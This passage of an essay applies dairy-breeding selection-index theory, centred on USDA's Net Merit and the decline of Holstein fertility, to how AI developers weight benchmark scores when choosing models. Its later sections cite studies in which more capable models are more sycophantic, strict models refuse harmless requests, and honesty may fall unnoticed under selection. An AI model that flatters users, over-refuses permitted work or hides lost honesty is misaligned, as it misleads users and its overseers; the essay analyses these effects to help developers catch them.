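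### From milk income to lifetime profit

USDA introduced Net Merit in 1994. It was the first USDA index to subtract the cost of the feed that extra milk requires, hence the word "net", and the first to include traits other than yield. The new traits were productive life, the time a cow spends in the milking herd before she dies or the farmer sells her, and somatic cell score, which measures the number of immune cells in the milk. Somatic cell score has a negative weight because a high score is a sign of udder infection.

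In 2000 USDA added conformation (udder shape, feet and legs, and body size) to Net Merit. It gave size a negative weight because a bigger cow eats more to maintain herself and the index already counts any extra milk she gives. In 2003 USDA added daughter pregnancy rate and calving ease. Later revisions added conception rates, deaths on the farm, six diseases and feed intake.

The table shows how the emphasis, in per cent, shifted according to USDA (2025) and VanRaden. It leaves out some traits with 1 or 2 per cent each.

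| Trait | 1971 | 1994 | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk volume | 52 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Fat | 48 | 25 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 27 | 22 | 25 |
| Protein | | 43 | 36 | 33 | 23 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Productive life | | 20 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Somatic cell score | | −6 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −10 | −4 | −3 | −3 |
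| Udder, feet and legs | | | 11 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Body size | | | −4 | −3 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −11 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | | | | 7 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Cow and heifer conception rates | | | | | | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Calving | | | | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Cow survival | | | | | | | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Feed intake beyond expectation | | | | | | | | −12 | −14 |

USDA calculates these percentages by multiplying each trait's economic weight by the standard deviation of its true merit, then dividing by the sum of these products for all traits, ignoring signs. In 2003 a point of pregnancy rate was worth $17 and the standard deviation was 1.4, so the product was $23.80. The product for protein was about $120, and the total for all traits was about $363. Pregnancy rate therefore got 7 per cent and protein got 33 per cent.

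A trait's percentage of the index can fall even if the trait hasn't lost value, because the percentages must add up to 100. Protein's share fell by more than half between 2000 and 2018, while the protein price in the index fell only from $2.55 to $2.17 a pound. Much of the lost share went to traits that USDA had not previously counted. The weight on pregnancy rate fell from 11 to 7 per cent after 2010, but the weight on fertility as a whole fell by less, because since 2014 the index has given another 3 per cent to two other measures of fertility.

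### What a pregnancy is worth

USDA defines an economic weight the same way Gibson does for sheep. It counts profit over a cow's whole life, so most of the calculations multiply a value per lactation by the number of lactations. For protein, the simplest case, the 2025 index assumes a price of $2.08 a pound, feed costs of $0.85 a pound and 2.70 lactations, which gives a weight of (2.08 − 0.85) × 2.70 = $3.32.

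Fertility takes more steps because nobody sells it. VanRaden and Seykora listed what each extra day open costs a farmer in 2003:

- $0.50 for semen and insemination labour
- $0.10 for watching cows for signs that they are ready to breed
- $0.12 for pregnancy checks
- $0.75 for a lactation that is longer than the ideal.

These add up to about $1.50 a day. They multiplied this by 2.8 lactations, allowing for cows that farmers don't try to breed again before culling and for the related fertility of heifers. A point of pregnancy rate corresponds to four days, so its value is $1.50 × 2.8 × 4, or about $17.

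The list leaves out the largest cost of infertility, which is that farmers cull cows that fail to conceive, because the weight on productive life already includes the value of a longer life. Adding that value to the weight on pregnancy rate would count it twice. The right weight on a trait therefore depends on which other traits are in the index.

By 2025 the value of a point had dropped to $6. USDA had moved much of the cost of repeated insemination into the separate weight on cow conception rate, worth $4.30 a point, but the two together still come to less than the old $17. USDA's worked example of a Holstein bull shows how little this counts for. His daughters should give 114 pounds more fat per lactation than average, which adds $571 to his total of $1,171. Their pregnancy rate should be 0.1 points below average, and that costs him 60 cents. If it were 3 points below, or 12 extra days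 open, he would lose $18, which less than 4 pounds of fat would make up. (Any effect on how long his daughters last would appear under productive life.)

True lifetime profit isn't a weighted sum, because the profit from each lactation is multiplied by the number of lactations. USDA uses a linear approximation, whose ranking correlates at 0.999 with the full formula's. So for dairy cattle, the objection that harm can rise sharply at some level matters little, at least when profit is the measure. Net Merit measures only profit. USDA writes that animal welfare may be a goal of society but assigns it no monetary value, so painful conditions count only to the extent that they cost the farmer money.

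### Why the correction took so long

The simplest explanation for the delay is that USDA had no genetic evaluation of fertility to put into an index until it released the first one in February 2003. *Daughter pregnancy rate evaluation of cow fertility* (VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues, 2002), which announced the evaluation, mentioned that many farmers had complained about how hard it was to get cows pregnant. USDA did not collect every insemination date nationally until 2003.

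But most of the necessary data already existed. A cow's calving date gives her approximate conception date, and the 2003 evaluation drew on over 40 million calvings since 1960. VanRaden and colleagues say that the national recording programme had offered such data for many years, but nobody evaluated them routinely because the heritability was so low.

This was a poor reason for leaving fertility out. Geneticists judge a bull by his daughters, and if a trait has heritability $h^2$, the reliability of an evaluation from $n$ daughters in different herds is

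$$\frac{n}{n + (4 - h^2)/h^2}.$$

With 100 daughters, a bull's evaluation has a reliability of about 0.89 for milk yield ($h^2$ = 0.30) and 0.50 for days open ($h^2$ = 0.04). With 300 daughters, the reliability for days open rises to 0.75. Breeders need larger families when heritability is low, and artificial insemination had given popular bulls hundreds or thousands of daughters. VanRaden adds that a cow has several fertility records but only one lifespan, and that her first fertility records arrive before the farmer culls her. Fertility evaluations were therefore about as reliable as those of productive life, which USDA had been publishing since 1994.

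In 1986 the geneticist A. E. Freeman predicted that selection for production might reduce fertility so much that breeders would have to select for it directly. He also asked whether physiologists might develop techniques that would make such selection unnecessary. Physiologists did develop new techniques, including hormone treatments that bring a group of cows into heat on the same day, but fertility kept falling.

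Evaluating a trait wasn't enough to keep it from getting worse. Evaluations of US Holstein bulls for calving ease, meaning how easily their calves are born, began in 1978, 25 years before Net Merit gave the trait any weight. Farmers used them to mate heifers to bulls whose calves were born easily and older cows to the others. This reduced difficult births that year but didn't improve the breed, and in the 1990s the genetic trend in difficult births due to the calf's sire worsened by 0.7 percentage points. VanRaden and Seykora attribute part of this to breeders' preference for large cows. When they gave calving ease a weight in the index, they advised farmers that a separate minimum standard for it was no longer needed.

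Some of the delay came from breeders, who don't have to use the index USDA publishes. VanRaden writes that many were slow to adopt the new traits after evaluations became available. Somatic cell score, which had a negative weight from 1994, still rose slightly over the decade, and so did body size. Cattle shows had long rewarded large, stylish animals, and he thinks shows may do more harm than good because the judges look only at visible traits. If breeders ignored the published weights, the outcome depended on the weights implied by the bulls they chose.

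USDA's scale for genetic merit can also make a loss easy to overlook. USDA rates each bull by its difference from a reference group, which it periodically replaces with a more recent group of animals. When a trait has declined, each replacement resets the worsened average to zero. The first fertility ratings, in 2003, used bulls born in 1995 as the reference, so a bull rated as average was average for a breed that had already lost fertility over several decades. A developer that compares each candidate only with the model in service would have the same difficulty noticing a gradual loss.

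### What productive life did for fertility

The genetic decline in Holstein fertility nearly stopped among bulls born after 1994, nine years before fertility entered the index. VanRaden and colleagues suggest that selection for productive life may be the reason. Fertile cows last longer (the genetic correlation between productive life and days open is −0.59), so selecting for longevity also selects for fertility.

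The figures for the 2000 index support this. The index gave fertility no weight, and its correlation with pregnancy rate among tested bulls was 0.00. The loss in fertility from higher yield roughly cancelled the gain from longer life, so a breeder who followed the index should have held fertility steady. Zero weight does not usually hold a trait steady, but the response formula predicts no change when the trait is uncorrelated with the index.

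The new index seems to have worked a little too quickly, though. Breeders had chosen the parents of a bull born in 1995 by 1994, so the index would have had to change their decisions almost at once, yet they were slow to take up its other traits. VanRaden and Seykora mention a second possible cause. From 1995 USDA adjusted each yield record for days open in the previous lactation, so a cow no longer got credit for milk that came from having conceived late the last time. They think the two changes together prevented much of the further decline.

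A correlated trait also gives protection only while the correlation lasts. In data from the early 1990s, the genetic correlation between milk yield and productive life was only 0.03, much lower than in earlier data. VanRaden and colleagues thought growing fertility and health problems might be the reason. Farmers used to keep their best milkers longer, but a high-yielding cow that fails to conceive leaves the herd anyway.

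### Norwegian Red and the Scandinavian indexes

Scandinavian breeders began recording health and fertility in the 1960s, without waiting for a decline. Sweden's national index had 12 traits by 1975, including fertility. Norway's index for the Norwegian Red, the country's main dairy breed, also included health and fertility early. VanRaden writes that before 1994 the only national indexes with health traits were Scandinavian.

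The Norwegians did this with a noisier measure than the one the Americans had rejected. In 2003 Norway evaluated fertility by whether a cow conceived at her first insemination, or at least did not return for another. VanRaden and colleagues put the heritability of such measures at 0.01 to 0.03. By the formula above, at a heritability of 0.02 a bull would need about 200 daughters to reach a reliability of 0.50, compared with 100 for days open. At least 13 countries had a fertility evaluation before the United States did.

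The Scandinavian programmes achieved worthwhile gains in health and fertility, which shows that selection on such traits can work. How American Holsteins would have fared under the same index is unknown, because the breeds differ, the Scandinavian farms are smaller, and nobody kept unselected Norwegian and American lines in the same barn for comparison. The Norwegian approach also slowed progress in milk, as any weight on fertility does. VanRaden's comparison of the American indexes of 2000 and 2003 indicates that the loss was modest. Adding fertility and calving ease and updating the prices lowered the index's correlation with protein from 0.81 to 0.74, but he expected overall genetic progress to be worth 2 per cent more.

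National experts still disagreed about the right weight. In 2003, 8 of the 12 largest Holstein populations had fertility in their national index, and its weight ranged from 1 per cent in Germany to 13 per cent in France. Some of this range reflects real differences between farms. Australian research suggested that fertility matters three times as much in herds that calve in one season as in herds that calve all year.

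### Recovery after 2003

VanRaden expected the 2003 index to raise the breeding value for pregnancy rate by 1.0 points over the next decade, reversing the loss of the 1990s. In 2008 the dairy industry introduced genomic selection, which estimates a young animal's breeding values from its DNA, using a large population of animals that have both DNA tests and records. Breeders can now select much faster because they no longer have to wait years for a bull's daughters to calve and give milk.

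*Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average age of the US Holstein bulls that sired the next generation of bulls then fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5. The genetic trends for fertility, lifespan and udder health, which had been close to zero, became large and favourable.

Genomic selection helps most with traits of low heritability, but it also speeds up gain by shortening the generation interval, which is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. The gain per year is the gain per generation divided by this interval, so cutting it from 7 to 2.5 years makes selection along one line of descent 2.8 times as fast.

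A shorter generation interval speeds up every change the index produces, including the unwanted ones. If genomic selection had arrived in 1985, when USDA's indexes contained only yield, it would probably have made fertility fall faster. Fertility's recovery needed both genomic selection and an index that already included fertility. García-Ruiz and colleagues' data can't separate their effects, because every bull in the genomic period came from a programme that used both.

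The measure of fertility has since become harder to interpret. Ag Proud's *Reproductive performance evaluations enter a new era* describes how breeding on US dairy farms has changed since 2003. Farmers now use hormone programmes more widely, and as cows produce more milk for longer, many farmers choose to wait longer after calving before inseminating them. Those extra days lower a cow's pregnancy rate as if she were less fertile. If a farmer deliberately waits an extra 30 days to inseminate a healthy cow, her record drops by 7.5 points.

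The wait before breeding wouldn't matter if the farmer treated the whole herd the same way, because the evaluation compares cows within a herd. But if farmers wait longest to breed their best milkers, high yield will look worse for fertility than it is. USDA now says that some differences in pregnancy rate may reflect management decisions, so it has moved part of the trait's value to cow conception rate.

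### The 2025 revision

USDA revised Net Merit again in April 2025 without adding any traits. Most of the change came from prices. Butterfat had averaged $2.88 a pound since 2021, well above the $2.10 the previous index assumed, and protein prices had fallen short of the forecast. The new index gives fat more than twice the emphasis of protein. Productive life lost some emphasis because beef and calf prices had risen, which makes culling a cow less costly. Deaths on the farm count for more because a cow that dies there can't be sold for beef, a loss USDA puts at $1,425 a cow.

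The new index has a correlation of 0.992 with the 2021 version among young Holstein bulls, and 0.981 among bulls that already have daughters' records. USDA estimates that the revision is worth $8 million a year nationally if every change is an improvement and every breeder uses the index. Earlier revisions changed the ranking more, particularly those that added new kinds of traits. The 1994 index had a correlation of 0.888 with the one before it, and the 2000 index 0.931.

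A correlation close to 1 shows that the choice between two indexes makes little difference to total merit. It is much weaker evidence about any single trait. If an index has no correlation with some trait, and a second index correlates with the first at $\rho$, then the second index's correlation with the trait can be as large as

$$\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}.$$

VanRaden put the correlation between the indexes of 2000 and 2003 at 0.98, for which this limit is 0.20. The index's correlation with pregnancy rate rose from 0.00 to 0.15, which changed the expected trend from flat to a gain of 1.0 points a decade. Even when the indexes correlate at 0.992, the limit is 0.13, which for pregnancy rate could mean a change of about 1.2 points a decade in either direction, more than Holsteins lost in the 1990s. A developer who finds that two ways of weighting its tests rank the candidates almost identically would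 still need to check each trait separately.

USDA publishes this check. Its 2025 report forecasts how each trait will change over ten years of selection on Net Merit. Productive life should rise by 7.7 months and cow conception rate by 2.2 points, but daughter pregnancy rate should fall by 0.2 points, which adds a little under one day between calving and conception. With only 2 to 3 per cent of the index's emphasis on it, pregnancy rate has stopped improving. The forecast fall may be a real decline in fertility or a result of farmers waiting longer to inseminate. Either way, readers can see it in advance, which they could not do with the decline of the 1970s and 1980s.

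The report also shows how poor measurement reduces a trait's influence. Feed intake beyond expectation has 14.2 per cent of the emphasis if USDA calculates it from the spread of true merit, but 6.8 per cent if USDA uses the spread of the estimates breeders have. The economic weight is the same in both cases. The share falls because researchers have measured the intake of only about 8,000 cows, and estimates for a poorly measured trait stay close to the average.

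### Separate indexes for separate markets

USDA publishes four indexes because no single set of weights suits every farm. All four use the same estimates of true merit. Cheese makers pay for protein and have no use for extra water in the milk, while processors of drinking milk usually pay nothing for extra protein. Farms that rely on pasture need every cow to calve in the season when the grass is growing, so late conception is a much bigger problem for them.

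| | Net Merit | Cheese Merit | Fluid Merit | Grazing Merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk volume ($ per pound) | 0.022 | −0.020 | 0.122 | 0.022 |
| Protein ($ per pound) | 3.33 | 4.73 | 0 | 3.39 |
| Productive life ($ per month) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate ($ per point) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 17.30 |
| Correlation with Net Merit | 1 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| Correlation with daughter pregnancy rate | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.04 |

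Cows need more feed to produce extra protein, so where nobody pays for that protein, its true value is negative. Fluid Merit gives it a weight of zero because USDA assumes a premium just large enough to cancel the feed cost. USDA openly says it does this to make the index more acceptable as a breeding goal. This is a small example of what Gibson and Kennedy warned about, choosing a weight for the result it gives.

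Grazing Merit gives pregnancy rate nearly three times the value that Net Merit does. The two indexes rank bulls in much the same order, but by USDA's method of forecasting, ten years of selection on Grazing Merit should raise pregnancy rate by about 0.4 points, while selection on Net Merit should lower it by 0.2. A farmer who chose the wrong index would lose only about 3 per cent of the possible progress in total merit, and might not notice the difference in fertility for years. A developer whose model serves very different users could likewise measure each candidate once and rank the candidates separately for each use. If the rankings disagreed, the developer would have to decide whether to ship more than one model or accept a worse result for some users.

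## Correlations among model scores, and whether the theory's conditions hold

USDA can forecast how each trait will respond to selection on Net Merit because it has decades of records on millions of cows. A developer would need comparable data on its candidate models, showing how their scores vary with one another and with the qualities users meet in practice. Most published evidence comes instead from researchers running public tests (benchmarks) on models that many companies have already released.

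### Which scores rise and fall together

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the single number that captured the most variation (about 71 per cent) in the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They then correlated this score with the models' results on common safety tests, scoring every test so that higher is safer.

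| Test | Quality it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Freedom from social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Freedom from social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

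For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved like two more capability tests. A developer choosing the most capable of these models would have gained on both without selecting for them, but would also have got a more sycophantic model. By the rule for correlated response, each standard deviation of gain in capability would have worsened the sycophancy score by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation.

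These models date from 2024, but newer studies find some of the same patterns. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 79.4 per cent of the variance in frontier models' scores on capability benchmarks, and its figures imply that it used 12 benchmarks. If a developer standardised 12 such scores and added them up, the total would have a standard deviation of about 10.7. A standardised safety score added to that total would have a standard deviation of 1, and so less than a tenth of the influence. Safety would have this little influence, despite being one of thirteen equally weighted scores, because the twelve capability scores nearly always rise and fall together.

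Safety tests agree with one another much less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks claiming to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. It is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases. A developer that relied on it would see bias scores improve as its models got better at reasoning, and would learn little about bias.

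*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, taken by 134 models, measured about three separate abilities. Three of the eight mostly measure how strictly a model refuses harmful requests. A fourth, which tests whether a model also refuses harmless ones, measures the same strictness in reverse. Strictness was almost uncorrelated with the ability TruthfulQA measures (correlation 0.01). So adding up the three refusal scores would count strictness three times and would not measure truthfulness, and the strictest models would tend to refuse harmless requests too.

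*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found no evidence that four safety benchmarks agreed in how they ranked 12 agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at what this means for a developer who compares candidates on one safety score. They used several benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. It is one of the weaker models in the group, and AgentHarm gives a model credit for any harmful step it fails to complete, so it may have scored well partly because it was incompetent.

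R-Judge's headline score gives credit for catching unsafe records but no direct credit for recognising safe ones. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

These are all correlations among scores, so they belong in the table $\mathbf{P}$. The formula also requires $\mathbf{G}$, which involves true merit. Noise that differs from test to test makes scores correlate more weakly than the qualities they measure. In the invented example, the true merits of appeal and honesty correlate at −0.5, but their scores correlate at only −0.2. Shared noise can make scores correlate more strongly than those qualities, and Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agree more than benchmarks that measure the same concept.

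Agreement between tests is also one of the few ways to estimate reliability. If two honesty tests measured the same quality equally well, with independent errors, the correlation between them would equal their reliability. The weak correlations among safety tests therefore mean that either the tests are unreliable or tests with the same label measure different qualities. Either problem would weaken an index built on them.

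### Why released models are a poor guide to candidates

Even perfect correlations among released models could mislead a developer, because its candidates come from a different population. Released models differ in size, age and maker, while the candidates for one launch usually share all three. The covariance across all models is the sum of a part between groups and a part within them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{between}}(x,y) + \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{within}}(x,y)$$

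Suppose capability and honesty each have a variance of 4 among released models, of which 3 comes from differences between developers and generations and 1 from differences among the candidates at one developer. If larger and newer models tend to be better at both, the covariance between groups might be 2.5. If candidates at one developer lose honesty as they gain capability, the covariance within groups might be −0.5. The covariances sum to 2, so the correlation is 2/4 = 0.5 among released models but −0.5 among the candidates.

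Ren and colleagues' data suggest that the between-group part of the correlation is large. Their models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to one that combines eight networks of 22 billion parameters each. The amount of computation used in training predicted ETHICS scores about as well as capability did. Two candidates built from the same pretrained model barely differ in computation, so the main cause of the correlation between capability and ETHICS scores would be missing.

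The correlations also depend on which developers' models are included. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.02 between AgentHarm safety and the R-Judge measure of recognising harmless records, across 18 models from eight organisations. Leaving out one organisation at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

Developers' choice of which models to release also changes the correlations. Suppose two qualities are unrelated among all the models trained, and developers release the half with the highest total. Among the released models, the two qualities would correlate at −0.47, because a model weak in one must be strong in the other to be released. If developers released only the best tenth, the correlation would be −0.71. An outsider would see a trade-off created by selection, which would not help predict how the two qualities relate in the next batch of candidates.

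A developer can't take its covariances from a public leaderboard. It can still use the result that a trait given zero weight doesn't normally stay constant. Without the covariances, the developer can't tell which way an unmeasured quality will move, but it has no reason to expect the quality to stay the same.

### Learning weights from past A/B tests

Internet companies have a better source in their own past experiments. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) used 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommendation system. The company wanted to improve a long-term outcome that is slow to change and noisy to measure, so it relied on short-term metrics as proxies. The researchers looked for the weighted sum of the measured effects on the proxies that correlates best with the true effect on the long-term outcome.

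For one proxy, that correlation is

$$\frac{\mathrm{corr}(\text{true long-term effect},\ \text{true proxy effect})}{\sqrt{1+\text{noise variance}/\text{true variance}}}.$$

The denominator equals 1 divided by the square root of the proxy's reliability, so the whole expression equals the correlation of true merits times the square root of that reliability. This is the breeder's accuracy when she selects on one trait to improve another.

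For several proxies, let $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ hold the covariances among the true effects on the proxies, $\boldsymbol{\Xi}$ the covariances of the experimental noise, and $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ the covariances between the true proxy effects and the true long-term effect. Without any restrictions, the best weights are proportional to

$$(\boldsymbol{\Lambda}+\boldsymbol{\Xi})^{-1}\boldsymbol{\lambda}.$$

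Since $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}+\boldsymbol{\Xi}$ is the covariance matrix of the measured effects, this is $\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{G}$ for a breeding objective with one trait. Tripuraneni and colleagues derived it from a standard finance problem, choosing the portfolio with the best return for its risk.

Tripuraneni and colleagues' method differs from the Smith–Hazel index in two ways. First, it requires every weight to be zero or positive, while a selection index can use a negative weight to cancel noise. In van der Werf's example, the breeder has an animal's own record and the average record of its full siblings. If siblings share an environment and heritability is above 0.7, the siblings' record gets a negative weight, because it shows how much of the animal's own record was due to the shared environment. Second, the method has only one objective trait, so it has no list of economic weights.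 A developer could remove this limit by calculating $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ separately for each quality it cares about and weighting the results by their economic weights, which would give the full $\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}$.

If the long-term outcome the company tracks did not include honesty, the method could make hidden deterioration worse. It would pick the best weights for that outcome, and honesty would change only as a correlated response. ShareChat's method picks weights for statistical power instead, but it also doesn't protect a quality that the company leaves out.

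Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate the true covariances with a model that separates real differences between experiments from noise within them. This matters because the noise in many proxies correlates with the noise in the long-term outcome at about 0.6. In a simulated example, the true effects correlate at 0.2, the noise correlates at 0.7, and the noise has twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then correlate at 0.53, so a developer who relied on that correlation would think the proxy is much better than it is.

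The best weights also depend on the size of the experiment. Small tests do better with steadier proxies, even if these follow the long-term outcome less closely than the noisy proxies that large tests can use. This matches van der Werf's point that animals with different amounts of data need different index weights on their raw records.

On held-out data, the combined proxy had an estimated correlation of 0.30 with the true long-term effect, against 0.26 for the best single metric. By a formula from Tripuraneni and colleagues, a correlation of 0.30 means the proxy gets the direction of the long-term effect right about 60 per cent of the time. This is modestly better than chance, even for a company with 307 large experiments. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the company can also measure the long-term outcome, though imprecisely. It gives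 the proxy more weight when the true effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome were more strongly correlated in past experiments. Breeders do much the same when they combine a noisy record of the trait they want with a clearer record of a related trait.

At five major updates a year, OpenAI's rate for GPT-4o, an AI developer would need about 60 years to reach 307 from launches alone. Staff could get there much sooner by A/B testing each smaller change to training before combining the changes. They would also have to assume that past and future changes come from the same distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption that doesn't suit every application, although they found no significant evidence against it in their own system.

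### The gain a developer expects and the gain it gets

A developer that estimates the covariances will get them somewhat wrong. Write $\hat{\mathbf{P}}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{G}}$ for the estimates and $\hat{\mathbf{b}} = \hat{\mathbf{P}}^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{G}}\mathbf{v}$ for the weights that follow from them. There are now three different gains:

- The optimum, $i\sqrt{\mathbf{v}'\mathbf{G}'\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}}$, which only a developer with the true covariances could reach.
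- The expected gain, $i\sqrt{\hat{\mathbf{b}}'\hat{\mathbf{P}}\hat{\mathbf{b}}}$, which the developer calculates from its estimates.
- The realised gain, $i\,\hat{\mathbf{b}}'\mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}/\sqrt{\hat{\mathbf{b}}'\mathbf{P}\hat{\mathbf{b}}}$, which comes from using the estimated weights in the real world.

The realised gain can never exceed the optimum, but the expected gain can exceed both. Sales and Hill (1976), in *Effect of sampling errors on efficiency of selection indices*, studied an index that combines an animal's own record with those of its relatives to improve a single trait. The realised gain was only slightly below the optimum even when the estimates were far off, and about 20 families were enough to keep the average loss under 1 per cent. The expected gain was more sensitive to errors in the estimates.

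In a second paper, Sales and Hill found that breeders will usually overestimate the benefit of adding another trait to an index. If the extra trait contains no useful information, the benefit they expect from it equals the loss it causes. A developer that keeps adding tests to an index and refitting the weights could therefore see its expected gain rise while its real gain falls. Sales and Hill also give a rough rule that the proportion of gain lost to poor estimates is a quarter of the squared relative error of the heritability estimate. An error of 20 per cent reduces the gain by about 1 per cent, and an error of 50 per cent reduces it by about 6 per cent.

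Small losses like these can hide large changes in individual traits. In the example with appeal and honesty, suppose the developer gets everything right except the correlation, using +0.5 from released models when the correct value for its candidates is −0.5. The table shows the gains at a selection intensity of 1.

| | Appeal | Honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | +0.70 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
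| Expected | +0.87 | +0.53 | 1.40 |
| Realised | +0.83 | −0.30 | 0.53 |

If the developer values the two qualities equally, it loses only 4 per cent of the optimum total, even though it has the sign of the correlation wrong. However, it expects honesty to rise by half a standard deviation, but honesty falls by twice as much as it would have under the best index.

Errors in the economic weights have a similar effect. In *The effect of errors in the economic weights*, Vandepitte and Hazel changed one weight at a time in an index for pigs. An error of 50 per cent in either direction reduced the realised gain by less than 1 per cent for every trait. When all the weights had random errors, and the typical error was as large as the weight itself, the loss reached about 15 per cent and the expected gain was 34 to 41 per cent higher than the realised gain.

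Errors in the weights matter more in the two-trait example than in the pig index. If honesty is worth as much as appeal but the developer gives it half the weight, the total gain falls by 9 per cent and the decline in honesty grows from 0.15 to 0.37. This fits Van der Werf's warning that the best direction depends heavily on the weights when traits are unfavourably correlated. A developer could reasonably conclude from Vandepitte and Hazel that it needn't worry about small errors in the weights if it cares only about the total, but it has to measure honesty to know that honesty hasn't fallen.

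### With only a handful of candidates

Breeders estimate covariances from hundreds or thousands of animals, but a developer choosing among five candidate models can't get useful estimates from those five. If their scores on two tests show no correlation, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.88 to +0.88. With 20 candidates it would run from about −0.44 to +0.44.

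Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and the R-Judge measure across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless ones. With 18 models, the correlation disappeared. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as two unrelated scores would produce by chance.

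The formula fails if there are too many tests, because the covariance matrix $\mathbf{P}$ has no inverse when it is estimated from five candidates and covers more than four scores. With exactly four scores the inverse exists, but the weights mostly reflect noise.

Kumar, Burdon and Garrick, in *Impact of Errors of Estimating Multivariate Genetic Parameters on Selection Efficiency*, simulated how much data an index needs, using two to four traits and families of 15 animals. The estimated index achieved on average 70.9 per cent of the optimum gain with 25 families and 95.3 per cent with 200. Putting the economic weights directly on the raw scores, with no covariances, achieved 82.9 per cent whatever the sample size. So a breeder with records on only 25 families, or 375 animals, would on average have gained more by using the economic weights directly than by estimating an index.

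The best results came from a compromise, which moves each estimated weight part of the way towards the economic weight:

$$\mathbf{b}^* = k\,\hat{\mathbf{b}} + (1-k)\,\mathbf{v}$$

The best value of $k$ was 0.65 with 25 families and 0.91 with 200. It was lower when the index had more traits, because there were more covariances to estimate with error. Kumar and colleagues could find these values because they knew the true covariances in their simulation. A breeder has only estimates, and Kumar and colleagues note that the gains predicted from those estimates give no real guidance on the choice of $k$.

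A developer with only a few candidates should set $k$ close to zero unless it has other data. This means applying the economic weights to the raw scores, after converting the scores to units whose value the developer can judge. In the invented example, this rule achieves 79 per cent of the optimum gain.

Other data might come from earlier launches, or from training dozens of variants that take little compute, to see how their qualities vary together. Like Cassell's heritabilities, the results would hold only for the kind of variation that produced them. Variants that differ in their random starting point might show a different correlation from variants that differ in training data.

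### When values and correlations change

The index assumes that each extra unit of a trait is worth the same. If harm rises sharply below some score, a developer needs a minimum score as well as weights. A test's scale can also break the assumption. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on one test of resistance to harmful requests. A model at 0.957 fails 43 times as often as one at 0.999, but a weight on the raw score treats that difference like the difference between 0.500 and 0.542, where the failure rate falls by only a twelfth.

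The developer can often fix this by changing the scale. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* estimates each model's ability from the particular questions it fails. On that scale the 67 models ranged from 1.2 to 6.1, so a developer could still tell them apart. The floors and response formulas apply to the new scale as before. If no scale makes the value of a unit roughly constant, the index still usefully ranks candidates with similar scores, because a curve is nearly straight over a short distance.

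Stable correlations are harder to secure. Lin (1978), in *Index Selection for Genetic Improvement of Quantitative Characters*, lists parameter changes due to selection among the theory's limits, along with sampling errors and the difficulty of setting economic weights. Dairy breeders saw a similar change when the correlation between milk yield and productive life shrank to 0.03, but they had years to notice it. An AI developer can change its training methods between launches, and a new reward signal or dataset may change how two qualities vary together. Training directly against a score can also weaken the link between that score and the quality it stands for (reward over-optimisation).

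Old correlations are risky to use. Ren and colleagues' correlation between sycophancy and capability comes from models whose makers had mostly not yet faced a public failure over sycophancy. A developer that now trains against it might see the correlation weaken or reverse, and a penalty based on the old figure would then be the wrong size. The formulas for a single round of selection still hold if the developer re-estimates the covariances, but forecasts several launches ahead, like USDA's ten-year tables, do not.

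### What one version passes to the next

Although a shipped model has no offspring, the breeder's main equation may still apply, because the next version may start from the shipped model's weights or reuse its training data and reward recipe. OpenAI developed each of its five updates to GPT-4o by testing changes to training. Developers don't usually publish enough about successive versions to show how much of any quality carries over, so the size of this effect is unknown.

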